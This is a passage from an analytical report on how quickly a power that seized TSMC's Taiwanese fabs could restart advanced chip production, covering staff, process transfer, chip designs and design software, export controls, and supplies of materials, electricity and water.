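TSMC's talks with Elon Musk show how closely it ties the process to its own staff. Musk wants to build a large chip plant called Terafab, and the two sides have discussed working together. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Wei said different ownership arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory. TSMC has commercial reasons to keep its methods to itself, but a seizure would still reverse the arrangement Wei accepts, because someone else would operate the plant while TSMC might still claim to own it.

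A captor would already have the buildings and installed machines, so the 42 months do not apply, and training time is a better guide. New engineers needed 12 to 18 months in a working fab alongside experienced colleagues, and World Journal gives 12 to 24 months for technicians in Arizona. If most of TSMC's staff had gone, a captor would have to train replacements in a fab that was not running properly, with few people to teach them. SMIC's engineers would learn faster than American graduates. If most of TSMC's staff stayed and cooperated, the captor could skip nearly all of this training.

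### A licensed process and a converted fab

Samsung's 14 nm licence to GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry, is closer to what a captor would attempt, because the receiving plant already existed and had skilled staff. GlobalFoundries gave up the 14 nm process it had been developing and announced in April 2014 that it would use Samsung's at its fab in Malta, New York, which was already making 28 nm chips. Samsung wanted the transfer to succeed because customers wanted a second factory that could make the same designs.

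GlobalFoundries qualified a first version of the process in January 2015, nine months after the announcement, and an improved version in the third quarter. It began to increase production in the fourth quarter, 18 to 20 months after the announcement. The first AMD graphics processors made there went on sale in June 2016, 26 months after the announcement.

GlobalFoundries had a good team, the complete recipe, the right machines and the inventor's help, and it still needed a year and a half to reach early volume production. Unlike GlobalFoundries, SMIC engineers in a captured TSMC fab would have the original machines, already adjusted for the process, but nobody at TSMC would be obliged to answer their questions.

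Micron made an unusual type of memory called 3D XPoint at its fab in Lehi, Utah, but decided in 2021 to stop. Texas Instruments bought the plant for $900 million, completing the purchase that October, and offered jobs to the people who worked there. It announced first production in December 2022, 14 months later.

Texas Instruments replaced Micron's process with its own, for analogue and embedded chips at 65 and 45 nm, which are far simpler than AI processors. A captor could likewise install SMIC's 7 nm process in some of TSMC's buildings, using the DUV machines and leaving the EUV machines idle. It would then depend much less on TSMC's engineers, but it would have to adapt SMIC's recipe to different machines and give up TSMC's better processes, which are the main reason for wanting the fabs. Fourteen months looks optimistic for 7 nm chips.

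| Transfer | Starting point | First volume output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab, 4 nm | Construction began, April 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 42–44 |
| The same fab | First machines arrived, December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 22–24 |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab, 3 nm | Machine installation began, third quarter or early fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 9–14 |
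| Samsung to GlobalFoundries, 14 nm | Licence announced, April 2014 | Fourth quarter of 2015 | 18–20 |
| Micron's Lehi fab to Texas Instruments, 65 and 45 nm | Purchase completed, October 2021 | December 2022 (initial production) | 14 |

Judging by these four cases, a team new to a process needs about one to two years to get from an equipped building to volume production. All four had willing suppliers and a cooperative owner or seller. A captor that had lost most of TSMC's staff would probably take longer, even though its machines had already run the process.

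### Why Intel copied everything

Intel had trouble moving processes even between its own plants. In the 1980s its development teams would perfect a process in one plant and hand it to another, where yields often fell and took months to recover. Engineers at the second plant had chosen different machines or made what they considered improvements. Each change seemed harmless, but some affected later steps in ways nobody had foreseen.

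Intel's answer was a method called Copy Exactly, which its engineer Chris McDonald described in the company's technical journal in 1998. The receiving fab had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless that was physically impossible or a change brought an overwhelming benefit. This included the machines and their settings, the purity of the chemicals, and the plumbing that delivered them.

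Engineers then checked the match at four levels. They compared the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas pressures and temperatures. They ran test wafers through single steps and measured the results. They took the same kind of measurements on real products partway through the line, and compared electrical performance, yield and reliability at the end of it. If two fabs differed at any level, they had to find out why, even when the new fab's figure looked better. Once the plants matched, no site could change the process by itself, and any improvement had to go through a joint review and then into all the fabs.

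Intel needed this discipline because its engineers did not know which of thousands of details mattered. By copying all of them, they could transfer a process without fully understanding it. This supports the case for seizure, because a captured fab is the original, with the same pipes, pumps and machines that gave TSMC its yields. A captor would start with a closer match than Intel could achieve in a second building.

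But the match would get worse with every substitution. Copy Exactly forbids changes like a Chinese-made pump seal, a photoresist from a new supplier or a chamber part copied from a worn original. Intel could trace a problem by comparing the new fab with the old one, step by step, but a captor would have only records of how its fab used to perform, unless it had kept one line running on the original parts and materials.

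### What a few experienced people can carry

The career of Liang Mong-song is the best evidence against this emphasis on large teams. Liang spent about 17 years at TSMC, where he was a senior research director, and left in 2009 after the company passed him over for promotion. He taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung and formally joined Samsung in 2011.

TSMC sued Liang and commissioned a comparison of its chips with Samsung's. According to the analysis, which Taiwan's CommonWealth Magazine later described, Samsung's processes had become increasingly similar to TSMC's from 45 nm through 28 nm, and the next generation would be even harder to tell apart. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

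By then Samsung was already ahead. It began mass production of 14 nm chips in early 2015, some months before TSMC's equivalent 16 nm process reached volume production, and won part of Apple's orders for that year's iPhone processor. This was the 14 nm process that GlobalFoundries licensed. Samsung had a large research organisation and had worked with IBM on earlier generations, so nobody can say how much of the progress was due to Liang, though the court case suggests that TSMC thought much of it was.

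In October 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, which was then struggling to get good yields at 28 nm. About two years later, in the last quarter of 2019, SMIC started volume production at 14 nm. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, Liang wrote that his team had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in a little over three years, and that other companies would normally need ten years or more. SMIC persuaded him to stay. In 2022 TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine.

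Before Liang, SMIC's founder, Zhang Rujing, had also been a senior employee of TSMC and left for the mainland in 2000, according to the Jamestown Foundation. TSMC later won lawsuits over patents and trade secrets that it accused SMIC of taking.

A captor might therefore need to win over far fewer people than TSMC employs. A few dozen senior engineers who knew which approaches had failed, and why, could direct thousands of less experienced ones and save them years of trial and error. The captor would need only some of these senior engineers to accept a good offer, and an evacuation that left them behind would achieve little.

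But Liang's letter credited a team of more than 2,000 engineers, and for most of that period SMIC could still buy foreign DUV machines and have their makers service them. Each of his best-known results came years after he changed employers. His career shows that a handful of people can bring a competent company up to an advanced process over two or three years. Restarting a stopped fab in a few months is a different task. A captor would need the shift engineers and technicians who knew the individual machines, and there are many more of them to persuade.

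Over a longer period, a seizure could give someone like Liang the EUV machines he lacked at SMIC. He wrote in 2020 that SMIC had begun work on the hardest parts of 5 nm and 3 nm, and needed only EUV machines to start full development. SMIC never received them, but if a few of TSMC's machines still ran after a seizure, SMIC's engineers could use them to learn EUV production with complete recipes for both nodes.

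## Chip designs, masks and design software

TSMC has no processor designs of its own, so whoever seized one of its plants would need chip designs as well as working machines and enough engineers. They could keep making Nvidia's processors with the masks already in the plant, or bring in designs from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Using Nvidia's masks would usually produce accelerators sooner, because redesigning a chip for a TSMC process takes a year or two.

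### Printing Nvidia's chips without Nvidia

A processor like Nvidia's Blackwell needs dozens of masks, at least one for each layer. If one is missing or damaged, the fab can't complete the chip. Fabs usually keep spare copies for products that sell in large numbers, but masks wear out. Particles settle on them, repeated cleaning damages them, and the thin film that protects an EUV mask degrades under the light.

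TSMC makes its own masks, so a captor might be able to replace them. The mask data on TSMC's servers already include every correction the process needs, so the captor could write new copies without redesigning anything. But the machines that write the masks come from Austria and Japan, and Japanese companies supply most of the blank plates. Departing staff could also destroy the masks and files within hours, more easily than they could destroy a lithography machine.

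Finished wafers then go through electrical tests, using a program the customer wrote for that particular chip. The program also determines which faulty blocks to switch off. Without it, a captor would have no quick way to tell which dies worked. Copies should be on the test machines at TSMC and at Taiwanese testing firms, so the captor may well get the program along with the masks.

An accelerator also needs firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip, and drivers, which let a server's operating system use it. Nvidia's processors run only firmware that Nvidia has cryptographically signed. Whoever seized the plants couldn't forge the signature, but they could copy signed firmware from a processor of the same model. Nvidia offers its drivers for download. China has plenty of Nvidia hardware to copy from. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites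 unnamed sources who put the number of smuggled Nvidia processors at 1.5 million. It is less clear whether Nvidia also loads secret values into each chip during testing, and whether a chip would start without them.

The remaining parts include circuit boards, power regulators and the switch chips that connect many processors into one system. TSMC also makes some of the switch chips, and Chinese companies can build the boards.

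None of these gaps seems likely to stop production of a chip that is already being made. But the captor would be limited to the designs it found. It couldn't correct a fault in the signed firmware, and it would never receive Nvidia's next generation of designs. Several more years of Blackwell chips would still be valuable to a government whose alternative is Huawei's slower processors.

### Why a design fits only one process

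Engineers designing a chip for a particular process need its process design kit. The kit includes transistor models and layout rules, defines the layers, and supplies adjustable ready-made components, according to *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026), which also covers the history of conventional chip design. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) calls the kit a "contract" between designer and foundry. Foundries normally share kits only under confidentiality agreements. *Enabling Capabilities for Infrastructure and Workforce in Electronics and ASICs* (2022), a report on chips for particle physics, describes an exception, a 130 nm process whose kit anyone can download.

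The layout of a Huawei processor designed for SMIC's 7 nm process would violate TSMC's 3 nm design rules almost everywhere. SMIC prints each of its finest layers with several DUV exposures, so designers have to split neighbouring lines between masks. TSMC prints many of those layers with EUV, and its rules allow different shapes and spacings.

The transistors differ as well. At these nodes each transistor consists of one or more upright fins of silicon, and a designer can add only whole fins. *CLIPGen* (2026), a program that designs the links between dies, uses this formula for the width in micrometres of a transistor with n fins:

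width = 0.01 + 0.048 × (n − 1)

The formula is specific to TSMC's 16 nm process. Two fins give a width of 58 nm and three give 106 nm, so a designer who wants 80 nm has to choose one or the other. Another process has different fins and spacing, so the designer has to choose again for every type of transistor in the circuit.

Engineers also can't shrink a chip's whole layout by the same factor, because the memory would then break its design rules. By TSMC's published figures, logic circuits take up about a third as much area at 3 nm as at 7 nm, but memory cells still take up nearly four-fifths as much.

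Much of a processor's design carries over to another manufacturing process, because engineers describe its logic in code that barely depends on the process. But they need new versions of the memory blocks, the analogue circuits that communicate with HBM, and the standard cells, which are the small circuits from which software assembles the logic.

Some of this work has become much faster. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said at a company conference that moving 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. An AI program now does it overnight on one processor, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia leans on AI pretty hard*. NVIDIA's earlier *Silicon Express Lanes* reports that engineers still designed a few difficult cells by hand.

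Analogue circuits are harder to automate, but *ReLay* (2026) describes software that moved small ones between older, open manufacturing processes. In simulations of 77 migrated layouts, redrawing the circuits changed their outputs by a median of 3.9%, while changing the process had nearly ten times as much effect. If the same holds at 3 nm, getting the circuits to perform properly in the new process will take more work than redrawing them.

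### From redesign to working silicon

The table gives rough times for an experienced team to move an existing accelerator to a new process if it has the design kit, current software and a working fab. The wafer time is the 120-day cycle described earlier, and the other figures are estimates.

| Stage | What the software does | Common programs | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting and simulating the logic | Runs the design's code to find errors | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium, Siemens Questa | 9–15 for the first three stages |
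| Layout | Turns the code into standard cells, then places and wires them | Synopsys Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus | |
| Final checks | Tests speed, power use and compliance with the design rules | Synopsys PrimeTime, Siemens Calibre | |
| Masks | Adjusts the shapes for distortion during printing | Synopsys Proteus, Siemens Calibre | 1–2 |
| Wafers | – | – | 4 |
| Packaging and first tests | Generates test patterns and helps to locate faults | Siemens Tessent | 1–3 |

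The first working chips would arrive after 15 to 24 months. If the design had a serious error, a corrected version could take another six to nine months. Engineers can shorten that delay by holding back some wafers before the wiring layers are added, because many errors can be fixed by changing only the wiring.

Tesla's AI5 processor is a recent example. Tesla prepared one version for TSMC's 3 nm process and another for Samsung's 2 nm process, which uses a different type of transistor, according to Jin (2026) in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*. DonanımHaber's *Tesla’nın tam otonom sürüşü mümkün kılacak yeni çipi paylaşıldı* dates a finished AI5 design to the last week of March 2026 and expects volume production in late 2026 or early 2027. The Samsung version was ready for manufacturing in July, several months after TSMC's, according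 to Shilov (2026) in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*. Tesla had help from both foundries and presumably worked on the two versions at the same time, so moving a design takes more work than the gap between them suggests.

AI could shorten the design stages further. Dally said it was not yet close to designing a whole processor by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Cadence (2026) has since reported more than 100 active customer engagements for its AI design agents, and Synopsys (2026) is developing a specialised chip-design model with OpenAI. If AI halved the design work, the total would fall to about 11 to 17 months. Even if design took no time, the masks, wafers and first tests would still take six to nine months.

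A state that planned a seizure could also start redesigning its chips years in advance. Chinese companies have worked with TSMC's design kits as ordinary customers, and in 2025 Xiaomi released a phone processor that TSMC makes at 3 nm. An accelerator is much larger and needs an HBM interface, but its designers would use the same transistors and many of the same rules. Even a redesign begun on the day of the seizure might add little delay, since the fab could need a year or more to recover. The designers could not test their first chip until the fab was running again.

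### How suppliers control the software

Most chip designers run design software on their own computers. When an engineer starts a program, it checks for a valid key on a licence server in the company's network. The key specifies which programs the company may use, how many people may use them at once and when it expires. The check usually works without a connection to the supplier, so Synopsys can't normally switch off a key that is still valid. But it can refuse to renew the key, stop providing updates and technical support, and close access to anything that runs on its own servers.

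Since December 2024, US export rules have controlled licence keys in the same way as the software they unlock, according to a June 2026 briefing by the ESD Alliance (2026), the design-software industry's association.

Losing software updates would harm a captor less than it would harm a company developing new processes, because suppliers revise their programs largely to support new nodes and rules. TSMC's 3 nm process would stay roughly as it was on the day of the seizure, so the software versions from that day would still work with it. If the captor changed the process to cope with different machines or materials, its engineers would have to update the kit themselves.

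### The restriction of May 2025

The United States briefly used this form of pressure in 2025, when it restricted exports of chip design software to China. *US lifts chip design export curbs on China* (Ma and Zhong, 2025) reports that Siemens received a letter from the Commerce Department on 23 May, and Synopsys (2025) received one on 29 May. Cadence now needed a licence to supply design software if any party to the deal was in China, according to a company filing cited by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). The stated reason was the risk of military use.

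Synopsys, Siemens and Cadence hold more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) reports that they suspended sales and technical access there. Smaller suppliers received letters too. A Bloomberg report carried by The Spokesman-Review describes the export restriction as part of Washington's response to Chinese limits on rare-earth exports. The two governments reached a trade deal in June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the restriction on 2 July. Siemens restored full access almost immediately, while Synopsys and Cadence took longer.

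The restriction lasted about six weeks, far less than it takes to design a processor, so we can learn very little from it about how Chinese companies would manage for years without the software. It does show that Washington can stop sales within days and will trade the restriction away for something it needs. If China controlled TSMC after a share purchase, it would have much more to offer in such a trade than rare earths.

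Some narrower controls on design software remain. According to the ESD Alliance, suppliers need a licence to provide software that they know will be used to design an advanced chip for production in China. That rule doesn't cover designs meant for TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Another control covers certain programs specially made for gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC uses at 2 nm but not at 3 nm. After an invasion, Washington would presumably extend its rules to Taiwan, but it couldn't retrieve software that Chinese companies already had.

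US rules require foundries to presume that advanced chips from designers without US approval are controlled AI processors, and a change that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customers obtain US licences. One source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been able to use TSMC's 7 nm process until then. These designers' masks may therefore still be in TSMC's plants, and their engineers know the process well.

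### Chinese software and Huawei's designs

China's own design software is still behind. Programs from Empyrean, a leading Chinese supplier, haven't matched those of Synopsys and Cadence, according to the research firm Kharon. It quotes the analyst Stewart Randall as saying that every chip design company he had met in a decade in China used at least one of the two. Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente* describes several attempts to replace them. Qiyunfang, a company linked to Huawei, said in October 2025 that more than 20,000 engineers used its programs, a figure nobody has independently verified. SEIDA promised software for correcting mask patterns by early 2024 but has since gone quiet. Researchers at Peking University have prototype software for designing chips with several layers of logic, and it shortened the wiring in test designs by 30%.

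Chinese design software would also need TSMC's design kit in a format it could read. TSMC supplies its rules as files for the big three companies' software, such as Siemens's Calibre. Chinese engineers could translate them, but a mistake in one rule might show up only when the finished chips failed.

An occupying government would probably avoid much of this trouble by using American software without permission. It would have little fear of a copyright suit, and it would also find installed copies at TSMC. Kharon reports that some Chinese start-ups already use adapted versions of hacked US programs.

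Huawei's record is stronger evidence than any of these market reports. The United States put the company on its trade blacklist in 2019, and Huawei has since designed several generations of phone and AI processors for SMIC's 7 nm class of processes. Outsiders don't know how much of that work it did with old American programs, hacked ones or its own, but losing official support did not stop it from designing large processors. It has had less chance to show that it could do the same at 3 nm.

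For TSMC's older processes, Huawei may not need to redesign anything. TSMC made Huawei's first 7 nm Ascend processor in 2019 and a 5 nm phone processor in 2020, before US rules ended those orders. It later made the dies that Huawei stockpiled despite export controls. If the masks or their data survived, a captor could print Ascend dies again once a 7 nm line was running. TSMC's original 7 nm process doesn't use EUV, so the captor could do this even if every EUV machine in Taiwan were disabled. The accelerators would be much slower than Nvidia's. An Ascend 910C, which uses two such dies, has about a third of the computing speed of a Blackwell B200.

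## Materials, gases, electricity and water

A captor could make Ascend dies on a restarted 7 nm line only while it kept the line supplied. A fab constantly uses blank wafers, chemicals, gases, water and electricity, and many of the specialised materials come from Japan, the United States and Europe. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant*, an opinion article, predicts that imports of materials "would dry up instantly" if China invaded. The fab would then run on its stocks for a while, and some would last much longer than others.

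### What a fab uses up

Each printed layer needs a fresh coat of photoresist. Acids and solvents clean the wafer between steps, and gases etch films or deposit new ones. Nitrogen, which gas companies extract from the air near the fab, keeps oxygen and moisture away from the wafers. Neon makes up most of the gas in a DUV laser.

Helium cools wafers and EUV machines. Engineers also use it to look for leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms slip through gaps that stop other gases, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The president of Polar Semiconductor, a chip maker in Minnesota, says in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* that 40 to 50% of the company's machines use helium.

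TSMC named its main suppliers in its annual report for 2022, but its latest report identifies them only by letter. Six companies made over 90% of the world's blank wafers. Six of the seven main suppliers of photoresist and other lithographic materials were Japanese. TSMC also warned that it bought some raw materials from a single supplier and might not easily find a replacement.

The table lists the main inputs, starting with those that would run out first at full production. The purities and shelf lives are typical values. TSMC doesn't publish its stock of each material, so the last column is a rough estimate.

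| Input | Main suppliers | Purity | Keeps for | Usual stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Taipower, the state utility | Steady voltage | – | Hours of backup, for essential systems only |
| Ultrapure water | The fab's own treatment plant | Impurities in parts per trillion | Hours | A day or two of untreated water |
| Nitrogen | Gas plants on or near the site | 99.9999% or better | Weeks as a liquid | Days |
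| Helium | Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products | 99.999% or better | About 45 days as a liquid, years as a gas | Weeks |
| Acids and solvents | BASF, Merck, Kanto-PPC, Tokuyama | Metals in parts per trillion | Six months to two years | Weeks |
| Photoresist | JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Metals in parts per billion or less | Three months to a year, refrigerated | One to three months |
| Neon | Gas companies in China, Ukraine and elsewhere | 99.999% or better | Years | One to three months |
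| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic | 99.999999999% silicon | About a year, longer with recleaning | One to three months |

The 45-day figure for liquid helium comes from *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. The report also quotes the head of the consultancy TECHCET as saying that stored helium leaks at 0.1 to 1% a month.

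A captor would probably not run every fab at once, so its stocks would last longer. According to TSMC, its four largest sites in Taiwan can together process more than 13 million wafers a year. The fab in the earlier examples finishes 10,000 a month, less than a hundredth of that rate. If the four sites held one month's supply of blank wafers, and all the wafers suited the fab's process, they would last that fab nine years.

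Materials that spoil don't stretch so far. If a stock would last S months at full output, the captor runs at a fraction f of full output, and the material keeps for L months, the supply lasts for

the smaller of S / f and L

A two-month stock of photoresist would last 200 months at 1% of full output, but it might go bad after six months. The captor could try using expired photoresist and accept more defects. A small operation is therefore likely to run short of photoresist long before it runs short of wafers or neon.

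A captor might also seize some of the suppliers. Most of TSMC's chemical suppliers have put their new operations near its main fabs, and GlobalWafers and Formosa Sumco make blank wafers in Taiwan. These plants would add to the stocks and perhaps to production. But they also import ingredients, including the purified silicon for the wafers, so capturing them would only postpone part of the supply problem.

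### Why a substitute takes months

A photoresist with the right formula can still react slightly differently to light, leave residue in narrow trenches or carry traces of metal that damage transistors weeks later. Engineers therefore qualify a new material before using it in production. They analyse its purity and print test patterns with it. They run some wafers through the whole process with the new material and others with the old one, then compare yields. Finally, they stress the finished chips with heat and high voltage to see whether they fail early.

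A single full comparison takes four months if the cycle time is 120 days. Qualifying a photoresist for an advanced process commonly takes six months to two years. Switching to another source of the same gas is simpler but can still be slow. In March 2026 the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that gas distributors might have to move their equipment and revalidate suppliers, which could take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

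A captor could save time by skipping the stress tests and accepting accelerators that wear out sooner. It could also test several substitutes at once on separate groups of wafers, changing one material in each group, but only while the old materials last, because engineers need them for comparison. If the old photoresist spoiled after six months, the engineers would have time for one full round of tests but not for two in succession. If the captor had to replace five materials on the same day and the yield collapsed, they would struggle to tell which one had caused it.

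### The bad photoresist of 2019

On 19 January 2019 TSMC discovered that a batch of photoresist had contaminated wafers in one of its Taiwanese fabs. According to TSMC (2019), one component of the resist had received the wrong treatment, and a foreign polymer had formed. Engineers did not notice the contamination until yields on 12 and 16 nm wafers departed from normal.

TSMC scrapped more wafers than it had first planned. This moved about US$550 million of revenue from the first quarter to the second, and the company recorded a loss of NT$3.4 billion (about US$110 million). TechPowerUp's *TSMC Revises Financial Outlook, Accounts for January Chemical Contamination and Lost Silicon* (2019) put the number of affected wafers between 10,000 and 30,000. That looks too low, because even with 30,000 wafers, the delayed revenue would be more than $18,000 per wafer, several times the usual estimates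 of what TSMC charged for a 16 nm wafer. At $4,000 to $5,000 each, well over 100,000 wafers would have been affected.

TSMC lost these wafers despite having an approved supplier, a mature process and a full staff. Afterwards it inspected wafers more closely during production and tightened its control of incoming materials. A captor would need these precautions even more because it would be buying from new suppliers. It would also need TSMC's chemists, not just the chemical laboratory it had seized. TSMC made up the lost wafers within a quarter because it could order good photoresist at once, but a captor might have used up its only supply.

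### Three supply shocks

Governments and wars have interrupted the supply of chipmaking materials several times, but fabs have mostly kept running. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, certain photoresists and fluorinated polyimide, a display material. Each licence could take up to 90 days. South Korea bought about 90% of its imported photoresist from Japan, but Samsung and SK Hynix did not halt production.

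South Korean chipmakers had stocks, and Japan approved the first photoresist shipments in August 2019. Samsung also bought EUV photoresist from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR part-owned a plant. South Korean firms learned to make more of their own hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began mass-producing the high-purity gas in 2020. Replacing Japanese photoresist was much harder. Japan delayed its exports but never stopped them completely, so the episode is weak evidence of how a fab would cope with a real embargo.

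Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a more severe test. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, had made roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both stopped production. Prices soared, but fabs used their stocks while producers elsewhere increased output and laser makers found ways for their lasers to use less gas. South Korea diversified its suppliers and began making more neon itself. China was one of the largest alternative sources, so it should have little trouble finding neon for any plants it seized.

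The helium shortage of 2026 directly affected Taiwan. Iranian strikes halted production at Qatar's Ras Laffan complex at the start of March, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped about a third of the world's helium supply in the Persian Gulf. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's chip makers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. No other major buyer depended on Qatar as heavily.

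In April TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had several helium suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term impact. He was right about the second quarter, when TSMC's revenue rose 12% and it used slightly more of its capacity than in the first. By July the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

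The fabs kept their helium partly because the two-thirds of world supply that remained was more than three times what the chip industry needed. The industry uses about a fifth of the world's supply, CBS News reports. The spot price tripled, but Small (2026), in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*, writes that chip makers can outbid anyone. Other users bore more of the shortage. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium the lab had used the year before. The shortage also affected some chip makers. One of Polar's three suppliers, for example, rationed the company's helium.

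In all three shocks, fabs could pay higher prices to other willing sellers. After an invasion, a captor would lose many of those sellers, including the American ones who replaced Qatar. It might still get helium from China and Russia. Russia restricted helium exports in April (La Nación, *US designates helium as a critical material*), and China temporarily banned its own in July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). China can therefore already reserve domestic helium for its own fabs, and Russia would probably sell it more.

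A government could also pay for helium substitutes that companies find too expensive. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) notes that other non-reactive gases exist but would cost far more. They also work less effectively. Neon, for example, conducts heat about a third as well as helium, so engineers would have to slow or redesign some steps.

Pham and Scholten argue that a fab like TSMC's cannot function if any one of its critical suppliers drops out. The shocks suggest that this claim is too strong for materials with other sources, at least over a few months. The claim may still be right for photoresist, because no fab has had to operate without all its Japanese suppliers at once.

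### Electricity and imported fuel

TSMC used about 25.55 billion kWh of electricity in Taiwan in 2024, around 9% of the island's total, according to Digital Citizen's *Taiwan’s Proposed Energy Law Could Force TSMC to Build More Power*. S&P Global Ratings projects that this share will reach 23.7% by 2030, according to a speaker cited in the Taipei Times (2025). That projection seems high. TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026) reports an internal Taipower estimate that the whole chip industry will use 52 billion kWh in 2026 and 110 billion in 2035. On that path, the industry would use about as much in 2030 as S&P expects TSMC alone to use.

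Taiwan generated 47.8% of its electricity from gas in 2025, 35.4% from coal and 13.1% from renewables, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan misses 2025 renewable target as coal power remains above goal*. Almost all the fuel arrives by sea. Taiwan usually keeps about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG) and more than a month's supply of coal. Renewables make up 11.4% of the electricity at TSMC's Taiwanese fabs, according to the company's *A Practitioner of Green Power*, but the fabs still rely on the public grid when the wind drops.

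The Hormuz closure also tested this dependence, because Qatar had supplied around a third of Taiwan's LNG. By mid-April the government had secured enough gas to last through at least May and was seeking more from other regions. QatarEnergy was still extending its suspension of contracts into early December, according to EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026). Taiwan could replace the Qatari cargoes because ships from other countries could still reach its ports.

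A Chinese blockade would stop those ships. Within about two weeks, Taiwan would have to ration gas and rely mainly on coal, wind and solar power. In principle these could still supply TSMC, which uses less than a tenth of the island's electricity, but a government under attack would have other priorities. The fabs might at least have time to shut down in an orderly way before they lost power.

Once China had taken Taiwan, fuel would be less of a problem. Its own blockade would be over, and unless the United States imposed one, China could ship coal across the strait from its mines. China would also need far less power to run the fabs than the roughly 2.9 gigawatts that TSMC draws on average in Taiwan. Even if a fab finishing 10,000 wafers a month used three times its proportional share of that power, it would need only about 80 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

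The grid itself may be harder to restore. The National Interest article predicts that China would attack Taiwan's electricity system, as Russia has attacked Ukraine's. Large transformers can take years to arrive, though China is the world's biggest manufacturer of them and could divert some from its own projects. Once power was restored, it would have to stay steady for weeks before the fab's engineers could rely on it.

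### Water

TSMC uses roughly 100 million tonnes of water a year, or about 270,000 tonnes a day. Its treatment plants filter the water, remove dissolved salts and kill bacteria before it touches a wafer. The fabs recycle much of their water but need a constant supply to replace what evaporates or drains away.

In 2021 Taiwan had its worst drought in more than half a century. The government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland and reduced the supply to industry. TSMC saved water and hired tanker trucks, and its fabs kept producing. The National Interest article says that TSMC's trucks can bring in over 150,000 tonnes a day, but this is close to the company's total daily use shortly before the drought. Trucks carrying 20 tonnes each would have to make 7,500 trips a day to deliver that much.

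The article is more convincing about the risks in a war, when missiles and sabotage could damage dams, pipes and reservoirs and the government might requisition the trucks. A captor could still supply a single small fab. With the same threefold allowance as for electricity, the fab would need about 7,500 tonnes of water a day, or 375 truckloads, which would be inconvenient for an occupying army but possible. Spare membranes and purification resins for the treatment plant might be harder to get, though China already runs similar plants for its own fabs.

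### What Chinese suppliers could replace

Chinese companies could supply most of the materials a fab needs at 28 nm and older nodes. They sell 300 mm wafers, cleaning chemicals, polishing liquids and many of the common gases, and Chinese fabs have already qualified many of these products. Whoever seized a TSMC building and installed a Chinese process there could use the materials qualified for that process.

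China's position is weaker at 7 nm, where SMIC still relies heavily on Japanese photoresist for the finest DUV layers. Chinese suppliers of that type of resist have a small share of their home market, mostly at older nodes. They might improve quickly if the government gave them priority and fabs had no alternative, but each new resist would still need months of testing.

EUV photoresist is the biggest gap. Chinese laboratories have published research on it, but no Chinese company is known to produce it for volume manufacturing. Without EUV machines, Chinese fabs have had no reason to buy it, and chemists have had few chances to test it. A working EUV line in Taiwan would let them test it, but unless they developed a usable resist before TSMC's existing stock spoiled, the line would sit idle until they did.

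China's own fabs could also run short of photoresist. Japan still sells it to many of them, and an invasion would probably end those sales along with the deliveries to Taiwan. SMIC would then need the scarce photoresist to keep making Huawei's processors. Any photoresist Beijing sent to a captured fab would be taken from a fab that was already running, with engineers who knew how to use it. China could stockpile photoresist beforehand, but most of it keeps for a year at best, so China would have to keep replacing the stockpile and could not rely on it for long after imports stopped.

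## Memory and packaging

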